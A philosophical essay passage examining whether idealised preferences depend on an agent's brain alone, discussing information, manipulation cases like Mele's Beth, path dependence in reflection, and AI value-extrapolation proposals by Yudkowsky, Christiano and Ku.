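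Adding true information works well when a desire rests on an obvious mistake. In one of Sobel's examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, without realising that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. If her aim is a happy marriage, the truth about him changes only her view of how to get one. Her duplicate may know a much more suitable man with the same name and do well to marry him.

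But she might want to marry *this man* whether or not they would be happy. Under the policy of leaving final preferences alone, learning that they would be miserable then gives her no reason to change her mind. The policy also preserves a man's disgust at a dish he has never tasted, if the disgust doesn't depend on any belief about the dish. Someone who turned to idealised preferences because people often want things for their own sake out of haste or ignorance will think the policy corrects too little.

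A defender could always insist that when information changes somebody's mind, it must have shown her how to get something she already wanted more deeply, and then no case could count against the claim. The test of supposing and learning helps a little, because it requires the deeper want to show up in what she says beforehand about the different cases. But people are not very good at predicting themselves, so a wrong prediction is only weak evidence against the claim.

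David Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, makes a different objection, that Hubin too needs to explain why some desires count and others don't. This objection is less worrying for an account of what an agent cares about than for an account of what is good for the agent. A man who wants the petrol in his glass only because he thinks it is gin doesn't care about petrol. We don't need a theory of the good to know that a means matters to him only for the sake of the end.

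### Treating the whole function as the value

Another reply accepts that information can change ends, but treats the pattern of possible changes as the value. For each brain b, we can define a new function I_b, which takes a world and gives the idealised preferences that an agent with brain b would have there:

*I_b(w) = I(b, w)*

We can picture I_b as a table with one row for each world. Duplicates have the same brain, so they have the same table, even if their worlds correspond to different rows. If an agent's values are the whole table, the brain-only thesis is true.

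Some ordinary wants have this conditional form. Suppose Ingrid wants to go to her brother's wedding if he would like her there, and to stay away otherwise. Going is worth 10 to her if she is welcome and −5 if she isn't, and staying at home is worth 0 either way. Her brother would like her there, but her duplicate's brother doesn't want her duplicate at his wedding. With full information, Ingrid would go and her duplicate would stay away, even though both women have the same view about both cases. We can describe their shared value as a single final preference over complete situations, and each woman learns from the facts which situation she is in.

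Ingrid's table describes what she now wants in different circumstances, while the professor's also describes how different circumstances would change him. In one row, he has dwelt on his colleagues' happiness and lost his attachment to Harvard, though at present he would want to stay even if they were happy. There may also be a row in which a long series of true but depressing facts about humanity has made him cruel. He might be horrified by some of these rows.

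The conditional reply is also suspiciously easy. For any function of a brain and a world, the brain alone determines how the output varies with the world, so the reply would work for every theory of idealisation, however bad. A woman's weight, for example, is her mass times the strength of gravity. Her mass alone determines how her weight varies with gravity, and her mass is the same on the Moon as on Earth, but she still weighs less on the Moon. An agent's pattern of responses may be a useful idea, as mass is, but showing that this pattern depends on her brain alone doesn't show that her values do.

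The table is also hard to use. A friend who wants to help the professor has to know whether he values staying at Harvard, but the table gives an answer only for a given row. If she picks the row for the actual world, she is relying on the external facts again. If she averages over the rows, she needs a weight for each one.

### Theories that welcome external facts

None of this should trouble Railton. Suppose Lonnie's duplicate has the same brain but a different stomach complaint, one that milk would soothe. Milk is then good for the duplicate and bad for Lonnie, and a theory of a person's good should allow for that difference.

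According to Zhuang, Railton bases what is good for people partly on facts about their constitution and circumstances because he wants their good to be something they can learn about by experience. Lonnie may happen to drink some clear liquids, feel better, and gradually come to want them whenever he is ill. His good must therefore be able to differ from his present wants and affect how they develop. Metapsychology's review of *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a collection of Railton's papers, adds that a complex of dispositional facts about A makes claims about A+ true. These descriptions are compatible because A's dispositions (the b in I(b, w)) determine how he would respond to information, and his circumstances (the w) determine much of what there is to learn. Railton's theory conflicts with the brain-only thesis only if someone uses it to define what A cares about, which Railton did not do.

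The philosopher Sharon Street also combines facts about the agent with facts about the world. On her view, which she calls constructivism, an agent has a reason to do something if this follows from its own evaluative standpoint together with the non-normative facts. These are facts that involve no claim about what is good or what anyone ought to do, such as the fact that a bottle holds petrol. Williams's man therefore has a reason to leave the bottle alone, while his duplicate has a reason to drink. Street's view includes no independent values for the standpoint to match, but an agent can still be wrong about its reasons, because it can be wrong about the facts or about what follows from its own commitments.

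Street's view and Brandt's look alike, but they use facts differently. Brandt is interested in what information would *cause* someone to want, and Street in what it would *imply*, given what the agent already values. In ordinary logic, if a standpoint S and a fact p together imply a conclusion R, then S by itself implies that if p is true, so is R:

*If S and p imply R, then S implies (if p, then R).*

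If "follows from" works like this in Street's view, the standpoint already contains, in conditional form, every conclusion that the facts support. Williams's man and his duplicate are both committed, before either reads the label, to leaving the bottle alone if it holds petrol. The facts can therefore give them different reasons even though their standpoints are the same, so a brain-only account of the standpoint remains possible. The professor's standpoint, however, did not imply that he should leave Harvard if his colleagues were happy, and the news merely had that effect on him.

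Critics object that, on Street's view, a perfectly consistent tyrant would have reason to torture people, a consequence Street accepts. This is a serious objection to a theory of what people have reason to do, but it doesn't apply to an account of what the tyrant cares about, since he may well care about torturing people. A more relevant limit is that a conflicted standpoint, such as Tomas's, may not imply an answer either way.

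### Why idealise at all?

These difficulties would disappear if we could do without idealisation. Enoch thinks that people who ground what is good or right in our responses have no good reason to idealise those responses. Their view leaves no independent fact for improved responses to match, whereas a kitchen scale's reading can match the flour's actual weight.

As Sobel presents the dilemma, theories based on actual desires have a natural justification but give hopeless results. Theories based on idealised desires give better results, but only by taking a justification from views on which value does not depend on desire. Enoch exempts philosophers who admit that they are revising the ordinary notion of value.

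Sobel replies that the purpose of idealising is to give people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. To find out which ice cream you like best, we might have you rinse your mouth between tastings and vary the order of the flavours, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil your impression of the first one. We could do this without any idea which flavour should win, and even run the test double-blind. Accuracy matters because a desire that depends on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not for that option as it is. Enoch was not persuaded, and defended his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

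Sobel's answer is convincing for ice cream. It supports giving the professor an accurate idea of life in Los Angeles, but not exposing him to *every* truth that might loosen his attachment to Harvard. He may learn nothing from his colleagues' happiness about what the job would be like for him. Duplicates can also share an accurate idea of a fully described option, so a defender of the brain-only thesis can use this justification for idealising.

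Williams had another answer, which Sobel reports and rejects, that any rational deliberator has a general interest in being informed. The gin drinkers do have such an interest, since a look at the label was worth 0.10 to each of them. But the calculation assumed that their utilities would stay the same. Suppose the professor now values staying at 10 and leaving at 6, whatever has happened to his colleagues, and thinks there is an even chance that dwelling on the news would make him leave. By his present utilities, dwelling on it is worth:

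*0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8*

Ignoring the news and staying is worth 10, so he has a reason not to think about it. So an interest in being informed can't by itself justify using information to change someone's ends. He would also need some other standard that favours the change, such as a wish not to keep attachments he would lose if he considered the facts carefully.

Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked how different the roles of idealisation can be. He argues that subjectivism itself requires us to idealise people's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. This allows for improvements that need no new information. For example, a person might need only time and patience to put her existing attitudes in better order, and her duplicate would have the same attitudes to put in order.

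### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Sobel defends idealisation but doubts that full information is possible. In one of his examples, an idealised woman needs to know what each of the first kisses she might have had would have been like, so that she can compare them all. But after experiencing a few, she can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone.

Connie Rosati has raised similar doubts, and Zhuang summarises one of them as a difficulty in comparing the outcomes and experiences open to a person. A woman may need a nun's faith to make sense of life in a convent, but a nun's scruples may prevent her from making sense of a life of gambling. If no single person can appreciate both lives from the inside, it is not clear whose preference between them should count as the informed one. A being with a much larger mind might appreciate both, but it might have so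 little in common with the original woman that we could learn nothing about her preferences from its own.

If full information is impossible, then I(b, w) is undefined on a theory that requires it, and duplicates can't differ in what they would want with full information. This doesn't help a defender of the brain-only thesis, because on such a theory neither duplicate has any values. A more modest theory, which required only that agents have no false beliefs that affect their desires, would avoid the difficulty about kisses. But the violation argument would still apply, since it needs only one relevant truth that changes final preferences in one world and not in another.

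The theory might instead allow several equally good ways of informing an agent, with different results. I(b, w) would then be a set of possible preferences, and duplicates would have the same values only if their sets matched. The professor might come to prefer either Los Angeles or Harvard, depending on how he took the news, so his set would contain both preferences. If his duplicate's set contained only a preference for Harvard, the two men would still have different values, even though both could have come to prefer Harvard.

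## Whether the origin of a value may count

Suppose a hypnotist gave Tomas his love of an uncluttered house last night, without his knowledge. Many people would say that this love isn't really his, and that a year of well-informed reflection starting from it would only develop the hypnotist's idea. On that view, an idealisation should leave out implanted values, even if nothing in the agent's present brain marks them as different. The agent's past then matters as an external fact, because two agents can reach the same brain state in different ways.

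Philosophers have mostly discussed implanted values in connection with moral responsibility and with autonomy, roughly a person's capacity to govern herself. But Christman (1991) points out in *Autonomy and Personal History* that almost any judgement about a person's welfare presumes that her preferences are in some sense her own. One could easily require the same of the preferences from which an idealisation starts.

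### Ann and Beth

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. In Cyr's version, in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but cares more about many other things, for reasons she has thought through over the years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires psychologists, who conclude that Ann is so productive because of how she ranks her values. A team of brainwashers then gives Beth the same ranking and wipes out everything that competed with it. Afterwards Beth stays at the office into the evening to review a manuscript, which she would not have done before.

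Suppose an evening of philosophy is worth 10 to Ann and an evening with friends is worth 2. Beth's figures used to be 3 and 8, but brainwashers erased them and implanted 10 and 2. If we strike out the implanted figures, Beth has no preference left between philosophy and her friends. A theory could restore the 3 and the 8 only by using facts about her past, since they are no longer in her brain.

Let own(b, h) stand for the values that count as an agent's own, given her brain b and her history h. Let R be whatever reflection a theory prescribes, with the same conditions for everyone. Then:

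*values(x) = R(own(brain(x), history(x)))*

If two women have identical brains but different histories, R may start and end with different values for each. This could happen even if both reflected in identical sealed rooms and learned nothing about their surroundings.

Ann and Beth don't yet show this, because their brains differ. Cyr calls Beth a psychological twin of Ann only "in the relevant respect". Beth still has her own memories, and she may wonder why the dinners she enjoyed last month no longer attract her, while Ann has no such change to explain. A defender of the brain-only thesis can therefore accept that the two women have different idealised preferences and attribute the difference to their brains.

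We can repair the case by replacing Ann with a duplicate of Beth who lived exactly the same life until last night. Copying Ann's entire brain state into Beth would also give the two women identical brains, but then it would be doubtful whether the woman who woke up was still Beth. Last night the duplicate lay awake for hours, thought hard about how she was living, and concluded that philosophy mattered more to her than anything else. Beth slept while the brainwashers put her brain into the same state, including a false memory of a sleepless night. This morning Beth and her duplicate have identical brains and would give the same reasons for going to the office. If Beth's love of philosophy doesn't count as her own and her duplicate's does, the brain-only thesis is false for idealised preferences.

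The repair also helps show what our intuitions about Beth depend on. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* describes a dispute over why we regard manipulated people as unfree. Some philosophers think it is because they lack ultimate control over what they do, and others because manipulation has damaged their psychological capacities. Any damage to Beth's capacities would show up in her brain, and her duplicate would share it. So anyone who still thinks the love of philosophy is foreign to Beth but not to her duplicate must be responding to Beth's past.

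### Frankfurt and the structure of endorsement

Harry Frankfurt held that the past doesn't matter in this way. In his view, people are responsible for what they do when they stand behind the desires that move them. One of his examples is an addict who can't resist his drug but is glad to be an addict and wouldn't want to be moved by anything else. Unlike an addict who hates the same craving, he has made it his own. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Frankfurt as saying of a person who is wholeheartedly behind a desire that "it really does not matter how he got that way." Frankfurt adds that the desire must fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's psychology to be "genuinely his".

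Endorsement and fit are features of the agent's present mind, so if we use Frankfurt's view to choose the values idealisation should start from, Beth and her duplicate start from the same ones. The view also excludes many implanted wants. If the brainwashers had given Beth a craving for philosophy and left her other values alone, she might have hated it, like the addict who hates his craving. We could then discard the craving from her idealised preferences without examining her past.

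The brainwashers can also implant the endorsement, and adding further layers of endorsement doesn't help because they can implant those too. Christman objects that someone could condition a person so severely that her whole life formed a coherent plan, all of it the result of manipulation. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, describes the worry as uncertainty about where the endorsing attitudes get their "authority to speak for the agent".

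Talbert nevertheless sides with Frankfurt about responsibility. He discusses another of Mele's cases, in which manipulation turns Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if this Beth maliciously injures someone, she acts from real ill will, and her victim can reasonably blame her without knowing how she came to have it. Many people will resist the conclusion about blame. The claim about ill will, which is the part that bears on her values, is harder to resist, because she does want to hurt her victim and treats that want as a reason to act.

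### Christman's test

John Christman tried to make autonomy depend partly on how a desire was acquired, without ruling out any particular way of acquiring it. On his original account, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her reflection must also be minimally rational, involve no self-deception and be free of influences that inhibit it. Christman replies to critics that, for any process they name, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. A philosopher who paid the dean's team to make her like Ann could therefore meet his conditions.

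Beth fails this version of the test because she would have fought the brainwashers if she had known what they were doing. But she would have fought them because of the values she held last week, which she no longer has. The test therefore depends on two facts about the past, how her values were changed and what they were before.

In later work, Christman made the present person the judge of whether her values are authentic. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, sets out Christman's revised conditions. A value is authentic if the person would not be alienated from it were she to reflect on it critically, in varied conditions and without distortion, in light of the process that produced it. She would be alienated from the value if she felt and judged that it had no place in an acceptable story of her life.

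It may seem that we could apply this version using the brain alone, since Beth's present brain determines how she would react to any given account of her past. But we also need to know which account is true. Suppose that Beth and her duplicate both still dislike being managed:

| What she learns about her love of philosophy | How either woman would react | Whose history it is |
|---|---|---|
| She arrived at it by thinking all night | She would keep it | The duplicate's |
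| The dean had it put there | She would reject it | Beth's |

We could fill in the first two columns from a perfect brain scan, but not the third. Beth's love of philosophy fails the test and her duplicate's passes, though they react to each account in the same way. We could instead use the account that each woman believes, which would make the result depend on the brain alone. But both women remember a sleepless night, so Beth would pass simply because the brainwashers had hidden what they did.

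More careful brainwashers would defeat the test even if we told Beth the truth. Someone who puts philosophy above everything might be grateful to the dean, and the brainwashers could make sure Beth was. Both women would then keep their love of philosophy on hearing either account. Weimer (2009) makes a similar objection in *Beyond History*. He argues that a person's present mental structure dictates her response, so Christman's later test will have trouble with psychological twins, whom we want to treat differently because of their different pasts. Christman himself had rejected a similar proposal by Robert Young in 1991, arguing that fierce conditioning could control how people reacted to learning about it.

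Christman could reply that Beth's gratitude distorts her reflection. But her duplicate would feel the same gratitude towards someone who had brought her to philosophy. If Beth's gratitude counts as a distortion only because the brainwashers put it there, the test again depends on her past. If only present defects count, such as confusion or an inability to question her own values, Beth need not have any.

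A defender of the brain-only thesis can use this problem. Suppose Beth minds where her values come from. Before she hears about the dean, we ask her what she would want if somebody had implanted her love of philosophy, and she says she would want her old life back. She then has a conditional preference, like Ingrid's about the wedding. Her duplicate shares it, and the past determines only whether the condition is true of each woman. Now suppose Beth doesn't mind, and would not mind however clearly she thought about it. Discarding her love of philosophy would then mean applying a standard she doesn't hold.

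This argument is convincing, but it leaves out people who couldn't have predicted their own reactions. Beth might say now that the origin of her values makes no difference, and then feel sick when she learns what the dean did. In that case the news would change what she wants, as news from Los Angeles changed what the Harvard professor wanted. A historicist will also say that Beth's indifference proves nothing if the brainwashers implanted it too.

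### Caring about something and answering for it

Perhaps Beth's past affects whether she is responsible or autonomous, but not what she values. This is consistent with Mele's own definition, on which a person at least "thinly values" something whenever she is motivated towards it and believes it to be good. By this definition Beth values philosophy the morning after, just as Ann does. Mele offers the definition only to clarify his meaning, not as a theory of valuing, but his argument about responsibility relies on Beth having new values. He holds, roughly, that people are not responsible for an action if they were responsible for long-standing values that ruled out even wanting to do it, and recent manipulation without their consent radically changed those values and made the action attractive.

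His account of autonomy is similar. As Weimer reports it, a person doesn't possess a value authentically if she acquired it by a route that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life and is practically unable to shed it as a result. On this account Beth possesses the implanted value, but not authentically.

The reasons for considering people's history when we praise or blame them also apply poorly to what they care about. Cyr thinks Beth is less responsible than Ann for her evening's work because Beth had less control over becoming the kind of person who would do it. This is plausible for credit, but whether someone cares about something depends little on whether they controlled how they came to care about it. Most people love their parents without having done anything to bring that love about.

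Cyr's own view is that history can reduce people's responsibility but can't by itself remove it. A similar compromise about values would still conflict with the brain-only thesis. Suppose Beth and her duplicate both value an evening of philosophy at 10 and an early night at 6, and the brainwashers didn't alter the second value. If an idealisation counts implanted values at half strength, philosophy falls to 5 for Beth and she ideally prefers to go to bed, while her duplicate still prefers philosophy.

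A historicist can reply that idealised preferences are supposed to represent the agent better than her present wants do. It would be strange to correct for Tomas's grief but leave in the effects of hypnosis. And if implanted values count, someone who promised to serve Beth's idealised preferences could end up serving the dean's.

This reply is a serious objection to anyone who uses idealised preferences to decide how to treat Beth. A friend who discovered the plot that morning might well want to reverse it, and would naturally appeal to what Beth used to care about. But the friend needn't believe that Beth still cares about those things. She can think that the dean wronged Beth, and that we should still give weight to Beth's earlier values although they are gone. Tomas's grief is different because his own present standards call for the correction.

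There is also some reason to leave an implanted value in place and let reflection deal with it. Cyr recounts Mele's continuation of Beth's story, in which, a year later, she has come to embrace the implanted values because they support what she always valued most, which the brainwashers had left intact. Mele and Cyr agree that manipulated people can in time become responsible for acting on such values. If a real year of experience can make a value Beth's own, it is not obvious why an imagined year of reflection couldn't do the same. But in Mele's continuation, Beth could judge the implanted values by values she already had. If the brainwashers had replaced all her values, she could have reflected only from the ones they gave her.

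### Agents without a past

Philosophers have also tested historical theories on "instant agents", who come into existence fully formed. Mele's Athena appears by magic with many beliefs, desires and values, and a robust ability to shed any of them. She has never done anything, so she can't have helped to shape her values. A theory on which people own only the values they helped to form would exclude all of hers, and her idealisation would have nothing to start from. That seems wrong if she already wants things. Mele isn't sure that Athena is possible, but he thinks that if she is, she could possess her values autonomously from the start.

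Mele therefore prefers a negative requirement, on which responsible agents need not have any past but must not have a past of a certain kind. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require more, namely that people have come to see themselves as agents, and as fair targets for praise and blame, in a way based on their evidence. Mele answers with the example of Phil, who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons change this belief overnight, and the next day Phil helps to build a house for charity, as he often does. Few people would say that he deserves no credit because the new belief didn't come from his own experience.

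Anyone who accepts Davidson's view of Swampman will deny that Athena wants anything, since she has no past to give her thoughts content. Mele describes another instant agent that avoids this objection. Scientists grow a cloned human body, keep it unconscious for years and then give it a copy of an ordinary person's psychology, complete with false memories. The resulting "minuteling" wakes and lives for at most a minute. Its attitudes derive from a real person's, and Mele thinks this is enough to make them real beliefs and desires. He takes no position on whether a minuteling is responsible for what it does.

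Suppose a minuteling has exactly the brain that Beth and her duplicate share. Technicians gave both Beth and the minuteling their love of philosophy, but a negative requirement on values counts only the minuteling's love as its own, because Beth had other values first and the brainwashers destroyed them. That is an excellent reason to say that Beth has suffered a wrong which the minuteling has not, but a much weaker reason to say that the minuteling cares about philosophy and Beth doesn't.

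Children raise a similar problem, since nobody chooses her first values. Cyr argues that people who have just begun to be responsible act from characters they have only by luck, and that manipulated people are not relevantly different. Mele replies that even small children have some control over their values, because they learn from the consequences of what they do. He compares Mickey, a kind little boy, with Mike, a rascal whose values manipulators replaced overnight with ones that match Mickey's. Both are kind to a playmate the next morning, but Mele is strongly disinclined to hold Mike responsible for his kindness. Mele may be right about how much credit Mike deserves, but a baby becomes attached to her mother before she has even the limited control he describes, and nobody would leave that attachment out of an account of what she cares about.

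Instant agents are also a problem for Frankfurt's side. Suppose the dean instead orders a dozen instant agents who wholeheartedly want to review manuscripts and nothing else. If only present structure counts, their idealised preferences will very likely be for more manuscripts, and the dean will have decided in advance what they would want after ideal reflection. A defender of the brain-only thesis has to accept this result. She can still object to making people in order to use them, but she can't object that the dean replaced their values, because they had no earlier ones.

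## Simulated reflection: which experiences the idealised agent is given

Suppose Tomas and his duplicate have identical pasts as well as identical brains, and neither piano has anything wrong with it, so no difference of fact or history separates the two men. To find out what either would want after reflection, we still have to let him reflect, in life or in a simulation, and his brain will receive inputs throughout. His brain determines how he would respond to each input, but not which inputs he gets.

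Let run(b, e) stand for the final preferences of an agent who starts with brain b and reflects in environment e. An environment is more than a list of inputs, because what a friend says to Tomas depends on what he has just said to her. It is a rule that gives the next input for anything the brain might have done so far. Leaving chance aside, duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same run(b, e) for every e. But a theory that identifies values with preferences after reflection has to supply an e:

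*values(x) = run(brain(x), e)*

The thesis that an agent's values depend on its brain alone is not threatened if every idealised agent is given the same experiences e, such as those of the standard sealed room, although somebody had to choose e. If e varies with the agent's surroundings, the thesis can fail, as it did when the idealised agent was given true information.

### Two arguments in either order

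The choice of experiences would matter less if everyone who heard the same things ended up with the same preferences. Suppose Tomas will hear two arguments about guilt. His aunt will argue that he should trust guilt because it is how decent people notice what they owe their families. His friend will argue that guilt is left over from childhood obedience, so he should discount anything that moves him only by making him feel guilty.

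Accepting either argument gives him a reason to reject the other. If he hears his aunt first, his friend seems to advise him to ignore his best evidence of what he owes. If he hears his friend first, his aunt's argument seems to come from the guilt. Suppose keeping his mother's things in the family is worth 6 to him for its own sake, an uncluttered house is also worth 6, and whichever argument he accepts changes the first value by 3.

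| Order | Keeping her things, at the start | After the first argument | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt, then friend | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Friend, then aunt | 6 | 3 | 3 |

In the first case he ends up caring more about his mother's things than about an uncluttered house, and in the second case less. In both cases he has heard the same two arguments, and nobody has lied to him. Hearing them again won't help, since he now has a reason to dismiss the one he rejected. Telling him that the other order would have led him to the opposite view might well shake him, but that is one more input, and the man at 9 may take it differently from the man at 3.

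If order affected beliefs in this way, we would call it a mistake. A juror who starts at even odds of guilt and hears two independent pieces of evidence, one that multiplies the odds by 4 and one that halves them, should end at 2 to 1 in either order. If the order makes a difference, she has broken the rules of probability. No similar rule determines what Tomas should want for its own sake. He may have his own standard against letting the order affect what he wants, as many people do once they notice that it can, but applying that standard might only return him to 6 and 6.

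Careful moral reasoning can depend on the environment too. Ku suspects that people's higher-order standards amount to some version of "reflective equilibrium", the method John Rawls described. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) explains that a person using this method compares her general principles with her judgements about particular cases, and where they conflict she revises whichever she is less confident about. Michael Smith notes that people who start out confident about different things may finish with different principles. This doesn't threaten the brain-only thesis, because duplicates start out confident about the same things. But in the "wide" version of the method, a person also considers the principles and reasons of others in her community, and duplicates may live in different communities.

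### Yudkowsky's and Christiano's designs

People who want to program an AI to work out what someone would ideally want must define the environment precisely. Their general approach, described in the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, is to specify an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. One reason for this, according to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, is that human values have changed in response to new evidence and ideas, so an AI should not simply learn a fixed set.

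In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, so far as their wishes would then agree. A person improved in any of these ways would still need an environment. If Tomas thought a thousand times faster, he would do a year's thinking in just under nine hours. A friend's one-minute answer would seem to him to take almost seventeen hours, so he would spend nearly the whole year alone unless his friends were sped up too.

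Improving his character looks like a safer change, because the person Tomas wishes he were is a fact about him now. But he may wish to be a man who honours his family and also a man free of guilt, and it may matter which he becomes first. Yudkowsky also asks what people would want if they had done more of their growing up together. Tomas and his duplicate could give different answers, since they may have different neighbours.

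The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, made the environment part of the definition. His program would model one person's brain and place the simulated person in a setting with unlimited computing power. Once the person had thought for as long as they liked, the process would produce a number, which the AI would try to maximise. Commenters on his forum post *Formalizing value extrapolation* point out that the AI would only have to reason about the likely result, as we can, rather than run the simulation, which might take more computing power than exists.

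One commenter compared the idea to kidnapping someone and making him spend the rest of his life in a box answering a moral question. He might become resentful, go mad after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Entertainment might distract him or change his values. Christiano replied that the person would have unlimited computing power and would probably begin by making himself a very pleasant place to work. The person might also create a community of copies of himself or simulations of other people to work with.

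This answers the worry about the box, but it gives the person's first few decisions a great deal of influence. The same commenter replied that the outcome could be chaotic, because those decisions would shape the environment in which the person made all the later ones. Building a world might alter his character, like "tripping on an untested psychedelic drug". Or he might start by simulating an attractive companion and never get round to the question. Christiano mentions another way the person's values might change. Someone who found himself with infinitely powerful computers would realise that he was in a hypothetical situation, and might then change his mind about how much people in hypothetical situations matter.

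If every brain starts in the same simulated setting, duplicate brains will build the same world and reach the same conclusions. Christiano's design is therefore consistent with the brain-only thesis, but only because he has fixed the setting. If early decisions have large effects, a window in the first room might change what Tomas finally wants, and nothing in his brain determines whether the room should have one. This is a smaller problem for Christiano's design than for a theory of what Tomas values, because Christiano was looking for a goal that an AI could safely pursue. He doesn't consider the design adequate even for that purpose, and claims only that, as far as he knows, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

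### Ku's final specification

Ku avoids choosing a single setting. Under the final specification in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the program simulates all possible continuations of an agent and combines their utility functions, giving more weight to some continuations than to others. With multiplication as the simplest way of combining her three factors, the weight of a continuation is:

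*weight(b, e) = optimality(b, e) × identity(b, e) × likelihood(e)*

Optimality measures how well the continuation's decisions about what to value and how to decide satisfy the agent's own higher-order criteria. The second factor, which Ku calls "agential identity", measures how free the agent's values remain from unrelated distortion during the continuation. Likelihood is the probability of the continuation, which I write here as the probability of its environment because chance is set aside.

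Ku first tried to extract the higher-order criteria from the brain and apply them directly. She came to think the brain was too messy for this, and that we can only simulate many continuations and combine them. Some of these would stray far from the original person, so she needs agential identity to ensure the program finds the person's own dispositions and not those of "a stranger or a funhouse mirror distortion".

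Ku combines the continuations with a social welfare function, a rule economists use to turn many people's preferences into one ranking. Here the "people" are possible futures of one person, and Ku compares the process to a parliament. Suppose half of Tomas's continuations, by weight, would most like to keep the piano, then to lend it to a cousin, then to sell it, and the other half rank these options in reverse. A commenter asked how such a rule would choose between the middle option and an even chance of the other two. Rankings alone don't determine the answer, and Ku agreed that she would probably have to extend the utility functions to gambles.

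The parliament may choose to lend the piano to the cousin, though no continuation of Tomas would have ranked that first. People expect such compromises from a parliament, but they are stranger as an account of what one man cares about, since they may describe a settlement between two men he could become. But Tomas is already divided about the piano, so a compromise may describe him better than either future self would.

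### Telling distortion from taste

The program needs to identify which changes in a person's values are distortions. One commenter doubted that it could, because "one person's bias may be another person's taste". The commenter also thought that much of what makes people unique lies in their distortions, so removing every departure from perfect rationality might make everyone the same.

Ku answers that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the agent's higher-order criteria. She expects noise, biases and mere associations to count, but her definition does not mention them. So the same change can be a distortion in one person and not in another. If Karin comes to prefer a painter's work because she has repeatedly seen it in expensive houses, and her standards give no weight to expensive houses, her new preference is a distortion. A man whose standards tell him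 to learn taste from the rich could acquire the same preference without distortion.

Ku also doesn't expect to make everyone alike. She mostly doesn't believe in norms that apply to all agents. She expects a lot of overlap among humans because of their shared evolutionary history, with subtle differences from development and environment. Even people with the same norm could remain different if the norm took account of each person's current state. For example, the norm "build on what you already love" would lead a cellist and a gardener in different directions.

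The commenter also asked whether a higher-order criterion could itself be a distortion. Ku says she wouldn't call it one, even if the person ended up rejecting it. She compares a rejected criterion to a reason that others outweigh. We can assess whether a criterion is rational, but only by appealing to another of the person's criteria or to the same criterion applied to itself.

This definition suits the brain-only thesis because it compares a change with standards already in the brain, so we can apply it without knowing what is truly good or what the neighbours consider normal. But it may count too much as distortion. Parents usually come to love a baby by spending time with it, without consulting any standard. Unless they have a standard that approves of becoming attached this way, their love counts as a distortion under this definition. Most parents probably do have one, at least implicitly.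 It is harder to say whether Tomas has a standard that approves of coming to love Schubert's music because his aunt plays it every evening.

Removing distortions also doesn't remove path dependence. In the example of the two arguments about guilt, Tomas assesses each one by the standards he has when he hears it. Unless he has a further standard against letting the order matter, the two continuations can score equally well on optimality and on agential identity. The order still decides what he ends up wanting, even though it isn't a bias in his reasoning.

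### People who don't want to change their minds

In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, a commenter suggested that competition for status might lead many people to want to protect their moral views from further reflection, and asked how Ku's program would treat them. Ku replied that her theory avoids such distortions and follows only the paths on which people reason correctly from their fundamental norms.

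That works for someone whose wish to stop reflecting conflicts with her deeper standards. Suppose Miriam belongs to a strict political group and has sworn never to reconsider its platform. If she took the oath to impress the other members, and her own standards require her to answer objections, the program can overrule the oath, because she reconsiders in the continuations that satisfy her standards.

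But suppose that the oath expresses Miriam's most basic standard, and that none of her other standards conflicts with it. Any continuation in which she reconsidered would then score badly on optimality, so the program would presumably leave her views unchanged. Ku's reply doesn't cover this case. Anyone who finds the result unacceptable has to impose open-mindedness on Miriam from outside, and is then describing what she would want if she were a different sort of person. The result is at least convenient for the brain-only thesis, because if every continuation with much weight ends with the views Miriam holds today, it makes no difference which experiences we give her.

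### Whether simulating a person carries the biases along

Another commenter asked how Ku's design compared with Christiano's, which seemed to depend less on controversial assumptions about the nature of ethics. Ku thinks status-seeking and other biases are a bigger problem for Christiano's design because it simulates the entire person, "which includes their normative reasoning but also all their biases". The simulated person might grow wiser, but he might also stay stuck in his moral blind spots, slowly go mad in such strange circumstances, or end up with values that no longer reflect the original person's. In Ku's view, clever safeguards would only patch over bad input, and it would be cleaner to identify a person's normative reasoning precisely and extrapolate from that alone.

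She adds that even the most virtuous people in history turn out to have had serious moral flaws, so she wouldn't trust the outcome to any one person's morality. Her objection is plausible, particularly about the effects of isolation. A simulated Tomas who had spent three hundred years among copies of himself might be a poor guide to what Tomas cares about.

But the two designs differ less than Ku suggests. By her own account in 2019, she had given up extracting a person's criteria and operating on them directly, and the continuations she simulates instead also contain the person's biases. Christiano relies on the simulated person to notice and correct his own biases, while Ku's program gives less weight to continuations in which biases have changed the person's values. Her method should do better if the program can correctly identify which changes come from the person's standards. If it gets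 those standards wrong, it will discount the wrong continuations, and no simulated person will be able to correct the error.

A different advantage of Christiano's method is that the simulated person can respond to considerations nobody foresaw. This person might discover, for instance, that the original question was confused, and work on a better one. Some of Ku's continuations could make the same discovery, but their influence would still depend on the weights.

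### Would everyone arrive at the same place?

None of these choices would matter if all reflection led to the same result. For the brain-only thesis, this requires only that *each* brain would reach the same final preferences in every suitable environment:

*run(b, e1) = run(b, e2) for all suitable e1 and e2*

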